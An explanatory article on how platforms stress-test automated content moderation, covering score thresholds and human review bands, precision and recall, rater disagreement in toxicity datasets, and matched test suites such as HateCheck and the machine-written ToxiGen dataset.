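# Stress-testing automated content moderation and deciding when a human should review

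## How automated moderation works and what a stress test measures

Automated content moderation is the use of software to decide whether posts on an online platform break the platform's rules. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so a model examines each post first and human reviewers see only a small part of the total. Most posts are easy to judge. Borderline posts, on which informed people or a policy's own criteria give no clear answer, are harder. A platform can use a stress test to find out how its model handles them. The test evaluates the model on cases chosen because they are likely to make it fail, rather than on typical cases. The results help the platform decide when to send a post to a person instead of acting on the model's output.

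The early tools were spam filters, lists of banned keywords and hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an upload with fingerprints of known terrorist or child abuse material. *Algorithmic content moderation*, by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, covers both hash-matching and a newer family of tools, predictive machine learning. According to the digital-rights group EFF, Facebook first publicly described using AI against extremist content in 2017, and platforms relied much more heavily on automation from 2020, when the pandemic cut the human workforce while social media use rose. The classifiers of that period learned from thousands of hand-labelled examples. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) points out that they might catch a specific insult but miss sarcasm or coded language. With large language models, a platform can instead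 give the model its written rules along with the post. Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that researchers long used as the default measure of toxicity, will shut down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

### One post through the system

Suppose a user writes "someone should teach you a lesson" under a stranger's post about football. The platform's policy, its written rules on what it allows and removes, has to cover this reply. In its policy on violence and incitement, quoted in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), Facebook accepts that people often make threats they do not mean, and says it removes language that incites or facilitates serious violence. The football reply could fit either description. Longer rules do not remove this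 ambiguity, and some platforms' rules are very long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues counted about 3,000 words of moderation policy at Bluesky and 26,000 at Meta in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026).

A model then gives the reply a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break a rule. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a language model does this. The input combines an instruction, the policy and the content, and the example prompt also includes the account's name, biography and country. The model returns a label (violation or no violation), a probability and a written rationale.

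The score alone does nothing to the post. At Meta, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model makes the prediction and a separate system chooses the action. That system needs thresholds, the scores at which its action changes. In a simple design with two thresholds, say 0.30 and 0.90, the system acts as follows:

- below 0.30, it leaves the post up;
- from 0.30 to 0.90, it escalates the post, which means sending it to a human reviewer instead of acting on the model's decision;
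- above 0.90, it removes the post.

The range between the two thresholds is the review band. If the football reply scores 0.62, a person should see it.

Real systems vary this design. The Facebook classifier in the 2022 study also had two thresholds, but it hid posts above the lower one and deleted those above the higher one, with a warning to the user. Companies that sell moderation as a service usually return a score and let the customer choose the threshold. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes some customers who send only the posts near their threshold to a person, and others who are short of money or staff and use a single threshold with no reviewers. The right thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of error does and on review capacity, the share of all content that reviewers have time to look at.

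An escalated post joins a queue. Meta ranks posts by how severe the possible harm is, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to violate the policy. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which describes Meta's queues, also includes the time a review takes. When a reviewer becomes free, they get the highest-value job that fits their skills, such as the languages they read. The football reply has only a handful of views and contains a mild threat, so it could wait a long time, and it has some effect on its target for as long as it stays visible.

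Reviewers may need more than the post itself to make a decision. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, they sometimes receive background on a word that some people use as a slur and others use with pride, and they can pass a case on to subject specialists. Meta also uses reviewers' decisions to train its models, so a reviewer's mistake can become a training label. The division of labour between human reviewers and AI is shifting, since Meta is testing more advanced AI systems for parts of its enforcement.

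If the platform removes the reply, its author can appeal. EFF argues that human moderators should decide appeals and that users should be able to supply context. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) recommends the narrower safeguard of not sending an appeal against a language model's verdict back to the same model. Appeals mostly reveal wrongful removals, because an author whose abusive post stayed up has no reason to appeal. The platform has to find missed abuse through user reports or its own sampling.

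### The kinds of model in use

Toxicity classifiers such as Perspective and the open-source Detoxify learn a fixed concept of toxicity from labelled comments. They are fast and cheap to run, but Mazzoni and Failla (2026) note in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that someone usually has to label new data or adapt the model when the policy changes.

Guard models are language models trained specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe. Developers built many of them to screen the prompts and answers of AI systems, and that skill does not transfer well to social media. Majumdar and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 on 1,000 random Bluesky posts, of which human annotators judged 2.7% unsafe. Using its own list of harms, it flagged 11.5% of the posts but caught only 42% of the unsafe ones. Llama 4, the general model that Llama Guard is based on, flagged 6.7% and caught 83%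 when the researchers gave it Bluesky's policy. Llama Guard improved when given the same policy, but still did worse than Llama 4. Shieldstral, a guard model designed to follow different policies, caught 96% of the unsafe posts, but it also flagged a third of all posts. Both guard models did worse than the general models they are based on, though two is a small sample.

General language models with a written policy are therefore the strongest of the three kinds in this comparison, but they are slow. In the same study, the open model Gemma 4 read about 49 posts with images per minute under the full policy. The researchers collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts between March and December 2025, or roughly 2,600 a minute, so keeping up at that speed would take around fifty copies of the model. Kath and colleagues describe a common compromise, in which small models handle most of the content and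 a large one handles the borderline cases.

### Counting errors

A moderation model can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an acceptable post it flags, and a miss is a violating post it does not flag. The table gives invented counts for two models on the same 1,000 posts, of which 100 violate the policy.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Violating posts missed | 10 | 70 |
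| Acceptable posts flagged | 70 | 10 |
| Acceptable posts left alone | 830 | 890 |

Each model makes 80 errors, so each has an accuracy of 92%. On a platform they would behave nothing alike. The usual measures bring this out:

- **Miss rate** is the share of violating posts that the model does not flag: 10% for A and 70% for B.
- **Recall** is the share of violating posts that it does flag, or one minus the miss rate: 90% and 30%.
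- **False-alarm rate** is the share of acceptable posts that it flags: 70 out of 900, or 7.8%, for A and 1.1% for B.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that really violate the policy: 90 out of 160, or 56%, for A and 75% for B.
- **F1** combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high: 0.69 for A and 0.43 for B.

Prevalence, the share of all content that violates the policy, is 10% here. A model that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate on these posts, only two percentage points below A and B.

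Published results include models with nearly equal accuracy but very different errors. Mazzoni and Failla tested two models, Jev and Laya, on 14,123 social media posts that earlier annotators had labelled offensive or normal. Jev's accuracy was 59.8% and Laya's 59.6%. Jev caught 90.7% of the offensive posts with a precision of 51.2%, while Laya caught 6.1% with a precision of 72.3%. Those figures imply that Jev flagged about 63% of the normal posts and Laya under 2%. If a platform used these models to remove posts automatically, Jev would take down a large part of ordinary conversation, while Laya would leave up nearly all the offensive posts.

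Sometimes two such models differ only in where the threshold is set. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024) asked GPT-4, now an old model, to rate the toxicity of comments from 1 to 10. When they counted every rating of 2 or more as toxic, recall was 95% and precision was 58%. When they counted only ratings of 10 as toxic, the same ratings gave a recall of 25% and a precision of 94%.

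AUROC measures the quality of the scores independently of any threshold. It is the chance that a random violating post scores higher than a random acceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4's ratings had an AUROC of 0.81. AUROC can also show that an apparent improvement is not real. When Mazzoni and Failla showed Laya five similar, already labelled posts before each decision, its F1 on the offensive-or-normal task rose from 57.3% to 59.3%, but its AUROC fell from 0.604 to 0.515. Recall rose because Laya flagged 97.4% of all posts, but it could barely distinguish offensive posts from normal ones.

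Prevalence affects precision even when the model does not change. Suppose model A runs with the same recall and false-alarm rate on a platform where 1% of posts violate the policy. Out of 10,000 posts, it catches 90 of the 100 violations and flags 770 acceptable posts, so its precision drops from 56% to about 10%. Kumar and colleagues found a similar drop with GPT-3.5 on Reddit. Its precision was 83% on a test set with equal numbers of removed and kept comments. On live comments, of which moderators removed about 2% on average, its precision was 6.2%, while accuracy rose from 70% to 90%. Part of the drop in precision may come from violations that moderators missed. In earlier research on a similar tool, Reddit moderators said they would have removed 95% of the flagged comments that had stayed up.

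### Typical posts and hard posts

A representative test uses a random sample of a platform's traffic to estimate how often the model errs in everyday use. It is a poor measure of performance on hard cases because they make up so little of the sample. Suppose 2% of posts are borderline, and a model gets 40% of these wrong and 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.8%. Halving the errors on borderline posts would lower that rate by only 0.4 percentage points, which could easily go undetected in a modest test sample.

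A moderation system can have high overall accuracy and still miss most unsafe posts, as Bluesky's did in a benchmark by Majumdar and colleagues. They drew 1,000 random posts and, separately, the 1,000 unmoderated posts most similar to ones Bluesky had already labelled. Human annotators found 2.7% of the random posts unsafe and 34.6% of the similar ones. On the random posts, Bluesky's live system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12. That works out to an accuracy of nearly 98%, even though the system missed about seven in eight unsafe posts.

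The set of similar posts works as a stress test of Bluesky's system. The system's recall there was zero by design, because the researchers picked only posts that it had let through. The 34.6% is the informative number, because it shows that looking near past decisions is an efficient way to find misses. The same posts were not especially hard for other models. Gemini 3.5, with Bluesky's policy in its prompt, reached an F1 of 0.83 on them, against 0.60 on the random posts. Some of that gap reflects the higher share of unsafe posts, which raises precision, but recall was higher too. Which cases are hard therefore depends on the system, so a platform that changes its model needs to look for hard cases again.

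Testers fill a stress test with cases the system is likely to get wrong, so the error rate on the test is not an estimate of the error rate on the platform. A system that gets 40% of the test wrong might get 1% or 5% of daily traffic wrong.

### What a stress test can answer

A stress test can address three questions: which cases fail, whether the model's own signals reveal those failures, and what human review would repair.

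Knowing which cases fail helps because different failures need different remedies. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 336 unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones and found 36 that the automated system had missed. In 22 of these, the commercial classifier behind the system had given a relevant category a score of at least 0.55, just short of the threshold. A review band below the threshold would have sent these posts to a person. In the other 14, no category used in Bluesky's rules came close to its threshold, though categories outside the rules scored 0.80 or more. Bluesky would have to change which categories its rules use to catch these posts, because a slight change to the existing thresholds would not have helped. The 36 misses do not show how many acceptable posts also score just under the threshold, and that number determines how much work a new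 review band would create.

Escalation can catch a wrong decision only if something distinguishes it from a right one when it is made. In the earlier example, a wrong decision with a score of 0.62 falls in the review band, but one with a score of 0.98 leads straight to removal. Bachar, Levi and Ben-Porat (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, train a second model to recognise risky cases from the first model's outputs, including the probabilities it gives to its own words. With some models, stated confidence alone can be enough. On the Bluesky benchmark, Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev was right on 94.3% of the posts where its stated confidence was at least 0.8, compared with 86.7% overall. Those posts made up 71.9% of the total. Laya's confident decisions were right 63.4% of the time, slightly less often than its decisions as a whole, so escalating its unsure cases would have left the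 worse part of its work automated. How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is distinct from calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the model is right.

To learn which errors human review would fix, testers have to give reviewers the failed cases and compare their decisions with a reference, which may be unreliable. Kumar and colleagues report that two raters who reviewed GPT-3.5's errors on the Reddit forum r/worldnews sided with the model over the human moderators in 48% of the apparent false alarms. Majumdar and colleagues had two members of their own team, who were not professional moderators, judge posts on which two models disagreed. When one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe, the two annotators agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. If posts like these were escalated, there is little reason to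 expect that two reviewers would reach the same decision.

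## What makes content borderline and how datasets record it

People may disagree about a post because they lack information, the rule is vague, they hold different values, or one of them made a mistake. Testers look for disputed posts in datasets of human ratings. A rating usually comes without a reason, so these datasets are much better at showing that people disagreed than at showing why.

### Why people disagree about a post

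In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) note that disagreement over moderation can reflect legitimate differences in values, but also missing context, unclear policies, poor-quality items or careless rating. Some kinds of language are also hard to interpret. The examples in this table are invented and mild.

| Source of difficulty | Example | Why people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | "See you after school." | It could be a plan between friends or a threat, depending on what came before. |
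| Sarcasm | "Great job, genius. The bridge only fell down twice." | The words are praise and the meaning is an insult. |
| Coded language | "You know what sort of people live across the river." | Locals know that this means one ethnic group. Outsiders see a remark about a neighbourhood. |
| Reclaimed slur | "Happy birthday to my favourite queer." | Friends who use the word about themselves mean it kindly. A stranger might not. |
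| Counter-speech that quotes abuse | "He told my sister to 'go back where you came from'. She was born here. Shame on him." | The author repeats an abusive phrase in order to object to it. |
| Unclear rule | "This minister is a clown." | The policy bans insults and allows criticism of politicians, without saying where one ends and the other begins. |
| Conflict of values | "No religion deserves special respect." | Some readers care most about free criticism, others about the dignity of believers. |
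| Rater error | "I could murder a curry." | A tired rater takes a remark about dinner for a threat. |

These difficulties need different remedies. The rest of the conversation would probably clarify what "See you after school" means, a second look would correct the mistake about the curry, and the platform can rewrite its rule on politicians. The readers already understand the post about religion, so more information would not settle it, and someone has to decide which value the platform puts first.

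Not all offensive content is borderline. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of eight countries in which views on sexually explicit language varied widely, but people in all eight saw support for mass murder as very harmful.

### From ten ratings to one label

To build a toxicity dataset, researchers usually pay several people, called raters or annotators, to judge each comment. Civil Comments, a large public example, contains about 1.8 million comments from a news-commenting platform that closed in 2017. Its raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave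 a conversation.

Each comment in the published data has a rater fraction, the share of its raters who called it toxic. Most users of the dataset turn this fraction into a yes-or-no label, with 0.5 or more counting as toxic. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) gives two examples. "Who would read a book by a woman" has a fraction of 0.83 and is labeled toxic, while "Why would you assume that the nurses in this story were women?" has a fraction of 0 and is labeled non-toxic.

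Now suppose that 5 of 10 raters call a comment toxic. Its fraction is 0.5, so it receives the same label as a comment that all ten called toxic. If one of the five had voted the other way, it would have received the same label as a comment to which nobody objected. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, measures human disagreement, how far raters split on an item, with a formula called binary entropy. For a rater fraction p it is

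H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when all raters agree and 1 when they split evenly.

| "Toxic" votes out of 10 | Rater fraction | Majority label | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | Not toxic | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | Not toxic | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.5 | Toxic | 1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | Toxic | 0 |

The comments with 4 and 5 "toxic" votes divided raters to nearly the same degree, but they have opposite labels. The label of an evenly split comment also depends partly on chance. If exactly half of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, a random panel of ten has a 62% chance of producing the five or more votes needed to label it toxic. A model that calls the comment acceptable would then count as wrong or right depending on which ten people rated it.

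The fraction is more informative than the label, but it doesn't distinguish raters who were unsure from raters who disagreed. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) defines it as the number of positive ratings divided by the number of raters. By that definition, a comment with five "toxic" votes and five "hard to say" votes gets 0.5, the same as a comment with five "toxic" votes and five "not toxic" votes.

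The number of raters also matters. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification* reports ten raters per comment and more than a hundred for some. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, report a range of four to ten, with more raters for the comments that were hardest to settle. A fraction of 0.5 from four people is weak evidence that the wider public is split. Even with many raters, as Yadav acknowledges, the fraction cannot distinguish a split over a subtle comment from one caused by raters' mistakes.

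### Why a toxic share needs a cut-off and a sample

About 8% of Civil Comments are toxic at the usual cut-off of 0.5, which means at least half the raters called the comment toxic. Yadav describes natural traffic in the same dataset as roughly 70% non-toxic but gives no cut-off. The two figures are consistent if the 70% are comments that no rater called toxic, since the other 30% would then include every comment that even one rater called toxic.

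Gordon and colleagues cite a similar case from a study of about 24,000 tweets. A majority of raters called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all the raters agreed on that label for only 1.3%. The researchers had chosen tweets containing words from a list of hate-speech terms, so neither number is an estimate for Twitter as a whole.

Sampling can change the share even when the cut-off stays the same. Yadav used three selections from Civil Comments, all with the 0.5 rule:

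- In the main set of 142,658 comments, 37% were toxic. Most came from a sample that deliberately included extra comments with fractions between 0.2 and 0.8.
- In a set of 435 comments for comparing several models, 50% were toxic.
- In a set of 56 comments, spread across the range of fractions, 59% were toxic.

The toxic share also varies by topic. Borkan and colleagues report 13.7% among comments that mention women and 28.4% among those that mention gay people. A figure described only as "the toxic share of Civil Comments" could therefore be anything from 8% to 59%, and a model's precision would vary with it.

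### How scores fall when every rater counts

Developers usually score a toxicity model against majority labels. Gordon and colleagues asked how well such a model does when each rater's view counts separately. They first removed some of the rater error so that a model would not lose points for disagreeing with a mistaken label.

Their method relies on cases in which the same person rated the same comment twice. Civil Comments has 100,696 of these repeated ratings. Gordon and colleagues define a rater's primary label as the answer that the person would give most often if they judged the comment again and again. Let q be the chance that any one answer differs from it. A rater contradicts themselves when exactly one of two answers is off, so the rate of self-contradiction is

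r = 2q(1 − q).

Among comments with a rater fraction just under 0.6, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives q = 17.6%. For a comment that 6 of 10 raters called toxic, the method estimates that 54% of ratings are primary "toxic" labels, 28% primary "not toxic" labels and 18% noise. Without the noise, about a third of the ratings still go against the majority, so careless rating explains some of the split but not most of it.

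The researchers then drew ten ratings per comment from these corrected distributions and used them to score a popular model from a public competition on the dataset:

| | Against majority labels | Against individual raters |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 |
| Recall | 0.827 | 0.499 |

The model's output was the same in both columns. A better model would not have closed much of the gap, because even one that always gave the majority verdict would have an AUROC of only 0.734 and a recall of 0.494 against individual raters. That recall means that about half of all "toxic" judgments, after correction for noise, concern comments that the majority considered acceptable. In the raw ratings the figure is 59%.

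The 0.734 limit applies to yes-or-no verdicts. A model that ranked comments by how many people object to them could have a higher AUROC, but a platform that has to keep or remove each comment would still go against the same minority. The limit also depends on how the noise is estimated. It is 0.697 with no correction and 0.806 with a second method, which predicts each rater's answers from those of similar raters. Gordon and colleagues checked their main method on 2,662 cases in which someone had rated a comment at least three times. The correction closed 35.5% of the gap between the uncorrected AUROC and the value based on each person's most frequent answer, so much of the error remained.

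Majority voting discards far fewer individual views on tasks with clearer answers. In the same study, a majority verdict matched 99.7% of individual views on the meaning of an ambiguous word, and 91.1% on which of ten kinds of object a picture showed. In Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), Gordon argues that any decision on contested speech will make some people unhappy, and that designers should consider who those people will be.

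### Datasets with more than a majority label

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, with the individual ratings of 11,143 people in the United States. Raters answered ten questions about matters such as insult, humiliation, dehumanisation and violence, each with several ordered answers, rather than simply deciding whether a comment was hateful. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) combines the answers into one continuous score. The scale runs from calls for genocide, through violence, dehumanisation, hostility and bias, to neutral speech, then to counter-speech and messages of support. Giving counter-speech its own place on the scale is useful because hate-speech models often flag it by mistake.

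The statistical model behind the score allows for strict and lenient raters. For comment n, question i, rater j and answer level k, it is

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ.

The left-hand side is the log-odds that the rater chooses level k over the level just below it. θₙ is the severity of the comment, δᵢ is how hard it is to reach a high answer on that question, and τₖ is how hard it is to reach that level in particular. The higher the rater's αⱼ, the worse a comment has to be before that rater picks the higher answer.

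If θₙ − δᵢ − τₖ is 0.5, a rater with α = 0 has a 62% chance of choosing the higher of the two answers, and a rater with α = 1 has a 38% chance. They will often disagree, but a single severity score can explain both raters' answers. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that raters do not have to agree as long as each is consistent. The continuous score also lets a platform's testers look for comments close to a policy's dividing line, wherever that line is.

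Kennedy and colleagues deliberately included many comments that an earlier model had scored as hateful or as possible counter-speech, and relatively few neutral or irrelevant ones, so the corpus does not represent ordinary traffic. Every comment had some chance of selection, so researchers can correct for this by weighting. A comment that was five times as likely to be picked counts a fifth as much. The data also include raters' demographics and the groups that each comment targets (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022, *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*).

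DICES has far fewer items and far more ratings of each. Its items are conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, so it is more useful for studying disagreement than for testing a social media model. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate all 350 conversations in one part of the dataset. They recruited for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, and dropped 19 people for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same answer. The remaining 104 judged harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations, and could answer "unsure". A second part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States.

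If all 104 raters split evenly on a conversation, each side's share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. For an even split among the 21 Asian raters alone, it is about 11 points, so a difference between two groups on one conversation may be chance. Patterns across all 350 conversations are more reliable. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, so researchers can compare one specialist's verdict with the spread of views among ordinary people.

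### How raters' beliefs and identities change the labels

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, ran two studies of which people find which posts toxic. In the first, 641 people in the United States rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. Participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard scale of racist beliefs.

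For the anti-Black posts, people who scored higher on that scale gave lower ratings for racism, with a correlation of −0.57. The correlation was −0.44 for being conservative and +0.53 for believing that hate speech does harm. The rater's race made less difference. On average, Black raters rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters rated them 3.59.

The pattern for posts in African American English was the opposite but much weaker. Raters with higher scores for racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these harmless posts racist, with a correlation of 0.09. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts.

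The second study, which was closer to how researchers usually build a dataset, had 173 raters and 571 posts. Two Black people, two white conservatives and two white liberals rated each post. Conservatives again rated posts in African American English as more racist, and the difference was largest for posts containing a reclaimed racial slur. Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of people low in racist beliefs. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call this comparison a pilot.

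These results show a limit of the adjustment in Measuring Hate Speech. That model gives each rater a single level of strictness, which cannot describe someone who is lenient about anti-Black posts but strict about African American English.

The choice of raters can decide a comment's majority label. Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of another would call a comment toxic. On a panel with equal numbers from each group, 55% of raters are expected to call it toxic, so it is labeled toxic. If four in five raters come from the second group, the expected share is 40%, and the comment is labeled acceptable.

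Groups of raters can differ little on average even when they disagree about many comments. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of raters judge 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, with five ratings per comment from each pool. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and did not differ significantly from those of the African American pool.

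On about 12% of comments, however, each of the two specialised pools differed from the control pool by at least one point on a four-point scale. The differences went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the averages. With five raters per pool, some of these gaps must be due to chance, but 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned one of the identities in the study, compared with about half of the comments with no gap. A platform that looked only at the averages could miss the comments whose ratings depend most on who rates them.

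### Recording opinions or applying one rulebook

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two ways to collect labels. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions, and the result is a kind of survey. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply written rules whether or not they agree with them. A dataset that doesn't clearly choose one approach is hard to use, because its labels mix raters' opinions with judgments based on rules.

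In their experiment, 60 people in three groups of 20 labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt that each tweet was hateful. The second judged whether each tweet met the criteria in detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
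|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The first group reached 73.9% agreement, but chance alone would have produced about 67%. Detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply, while a short definition did not help. The raters in the third group seem to have relied on their own views. Civil Comments also uses a brief definition of toxicity, so its rater fractions are probably better evidence of how readers react than of how a detailed policy applies.

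A platform that enforces a policy needs prescriptive labels to train and test its model. The raters in Civil Comments were not applying any platform's policy, so *The Disagreement Deconvolution* does not show that such a model is wrong on half the toxic posts. When raters with a rulebook disagree, either someone misapplied the rules or the rules are inadequate, and the platform can address both problems. But guidelines never cover every case, and working moderators also disagree. High agreement does not make a rule fair, because raters can consistently apply a rule that treats a dialect as abuse.

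If the raters resemble a platform's users, descriptive labels can show which decisions those users are likely to dispute and which groups would object. According to Röttger and colleagues, this requires dozens or even hundreds of raters per post. Most datasets have far fewer. Whether a split in descriptive labels is a good reason to escalate a post is a separate question.

Having both trained raters and ordinary users label the same posts would help to separate the causes of disagreement. If trained raters agree that the policy allows "No religion deserves special respect" but ordinary users are divided, the rule is clear and the users disagree about values. If trained raters are also divided over "This minister is a clown", the rule on insults is the first thing to check.

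It would also help to know which rule each rater applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually do not record this and proposes that they should. If one rater removes a post as a threat and another removes it as an insult, their labels match even though they understood the post differently.

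## How a stress-test dataset is built

A stress test starts with a claim that its results could contradict, such as "The model flags racist abuse and leaves alone posts that quote the abuse to condemn it." This claim could be false in two ways, and its wording makes clear which cases the testers need. "The model is good at hate speech" would be too vague. The testers then list the failures they suspect, collect or write cases for each one, label the cases under a stated policy and check the labels. Finally, they freeze the dataset, run the model on it and report the results separately for each type of failure.

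*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) followed these steps for English hate speech. To find likely failures, the researchers reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees worried about systems flagging counter-speech, and one described this happening to people who quote a hateful remark to call out its author. The researchers drew up 59 candidate tests and kept 29, dropping any that needed context beyond a single text or had no clear right answer. They excluded humour because whether a joke is hateful depends on the reader's values, which leaves no clear right answer.

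HateCheck's cases are hard for models but easy for people, and hardly any are borderline. They can show that a model misreads clear cases that look like borderline ones, but testing it on posts people disagree about requires a different kind of sample.

### HateCheck and its matched pairs

Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hateful cases, such as threats, dehumanising descriptions and slurs. The other 11 contain acceptable cases that resemble them. The researchers made each acceptable case by changing a hateful one as little as possible, so "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". A model that flags both is probably reacting only to the word "immigrants".

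Most cases come from 460 templates with a gap for the name of a group. The researchers filled each gap with seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people, so that every group has the same number of cases. Their policy defined hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Ten trained annotators checked the labels, with five judging each case. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.93, and at least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the 3,901 cases. The researchers dropped the other 22 cases and all others made from the same templates, which kept the number of cases equal across groups. That left 3,728 cases, 69% of them hateful.

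The table shows some of the hateful tests beside acceptable contrasts. The percentages are Perspective's accuracy in December 2020, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Hateful test | Correct | Acceptable contrast | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike: "I hate [group]" | 98.6% | Praise: "I love [group]" | 54.0% |
| Negated praise: "[group] lives do not matter" | 96.4% | Negated hate: "No [group] deserves to die" | 3.8% |
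| Dehumanising descriptions | 98.6% | Counter-speech that quotes hate | 15.6% |
| Slurs used as abuse | 66.0% | Reclaimed slurs | 28.4% |
| Hate with swearing | 100% | Harmless swearing | 98.0% |

These scores are now out of date, but they show what a matched design can reveal. Perspective failed when a few extra words reversed the meaning of a hateful phrase. It handled both hateful and non-hateful swearing well, so offensive words in general were not the problem.

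Overall, Perspective was right on 89.5% of the hateful cases and 48.2% of the acceptable ones. SiftNinja, a rival commercial product, had the opposite problem. It was right on 9.0% of the hateful cases and 86.6% of the acceptable ones. Two classifiers that the researchers trained on public collections of tweets were right on 63.2% and 60.2% of all cases. A model that flagged every case would have scored 68.8%, because 68.8% of the cases were hateful. Testers should therefore report results for harmful and acceptable cases separately.

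Even the result for one test can be too coarse. HateCheck has 81 reclaimed-slur cases built on five words. Perspective was right on 28.4% of them overall, but it misclassified all 51 cases with three of the words and got 23 of the 30 cases with the other two right. The templates also allow comparisons between groups. One of the trained classifiers was right on 35% of the template cases about women and on 69% to 74% of the same sentences about each of the other six groups.

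Good results on these tests are less informative than bad ones. As Röttger and colleagues point out, a high score on one test shows only that the model lacks that particular weakness, not that it understands negation or counter-speech in general.

Later teams extended the method to other languages. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual HateCheck*, had native speakers adapt the cases into ten languages, for a total of 36,582 cases. They left out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent, so a platform that wants to test them in Polish or Hindi would need to write its own cases. A model they trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts reached an average F1 of 84.7% on ordinary Spanish test data and 69.5% on the Spanish version of HateCheck. The model's accuracy on counter-speech that quotes hate ranged from 10% in Arabic to 61% in Polish.

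*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese and tested general language models. OpenAI's o3, since superseded, did best, with an F1 between 80% in Thai and 89% in Indonesian. Counter-speech was still the weakest area across the models before any extra training.

### Cases written by a language model

Hand-written cases are expensive, and implicit toxicity is hard to collect because it contains no slurs or swear words to search for. Collected data can also teach a model to treat any mention of a group as a sign of abuse. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites a dataset in which over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic.

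ToxiGen is a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, written by GPT-3, an early large language model. For each group, the researchers gathered one set of harmless example sentences and one set of toxic ones, then prompted the model to write similar statements. Each statement is labelled harmless or toxic according to the prompt that produced it. About half the statements for each group are labelled toxic, and 98.2% of all the statements contain no explicit language. For 14,174 statements, the researchers also used a toxicity classifier during generation to steer the text towards cases the classifier would get wrong.

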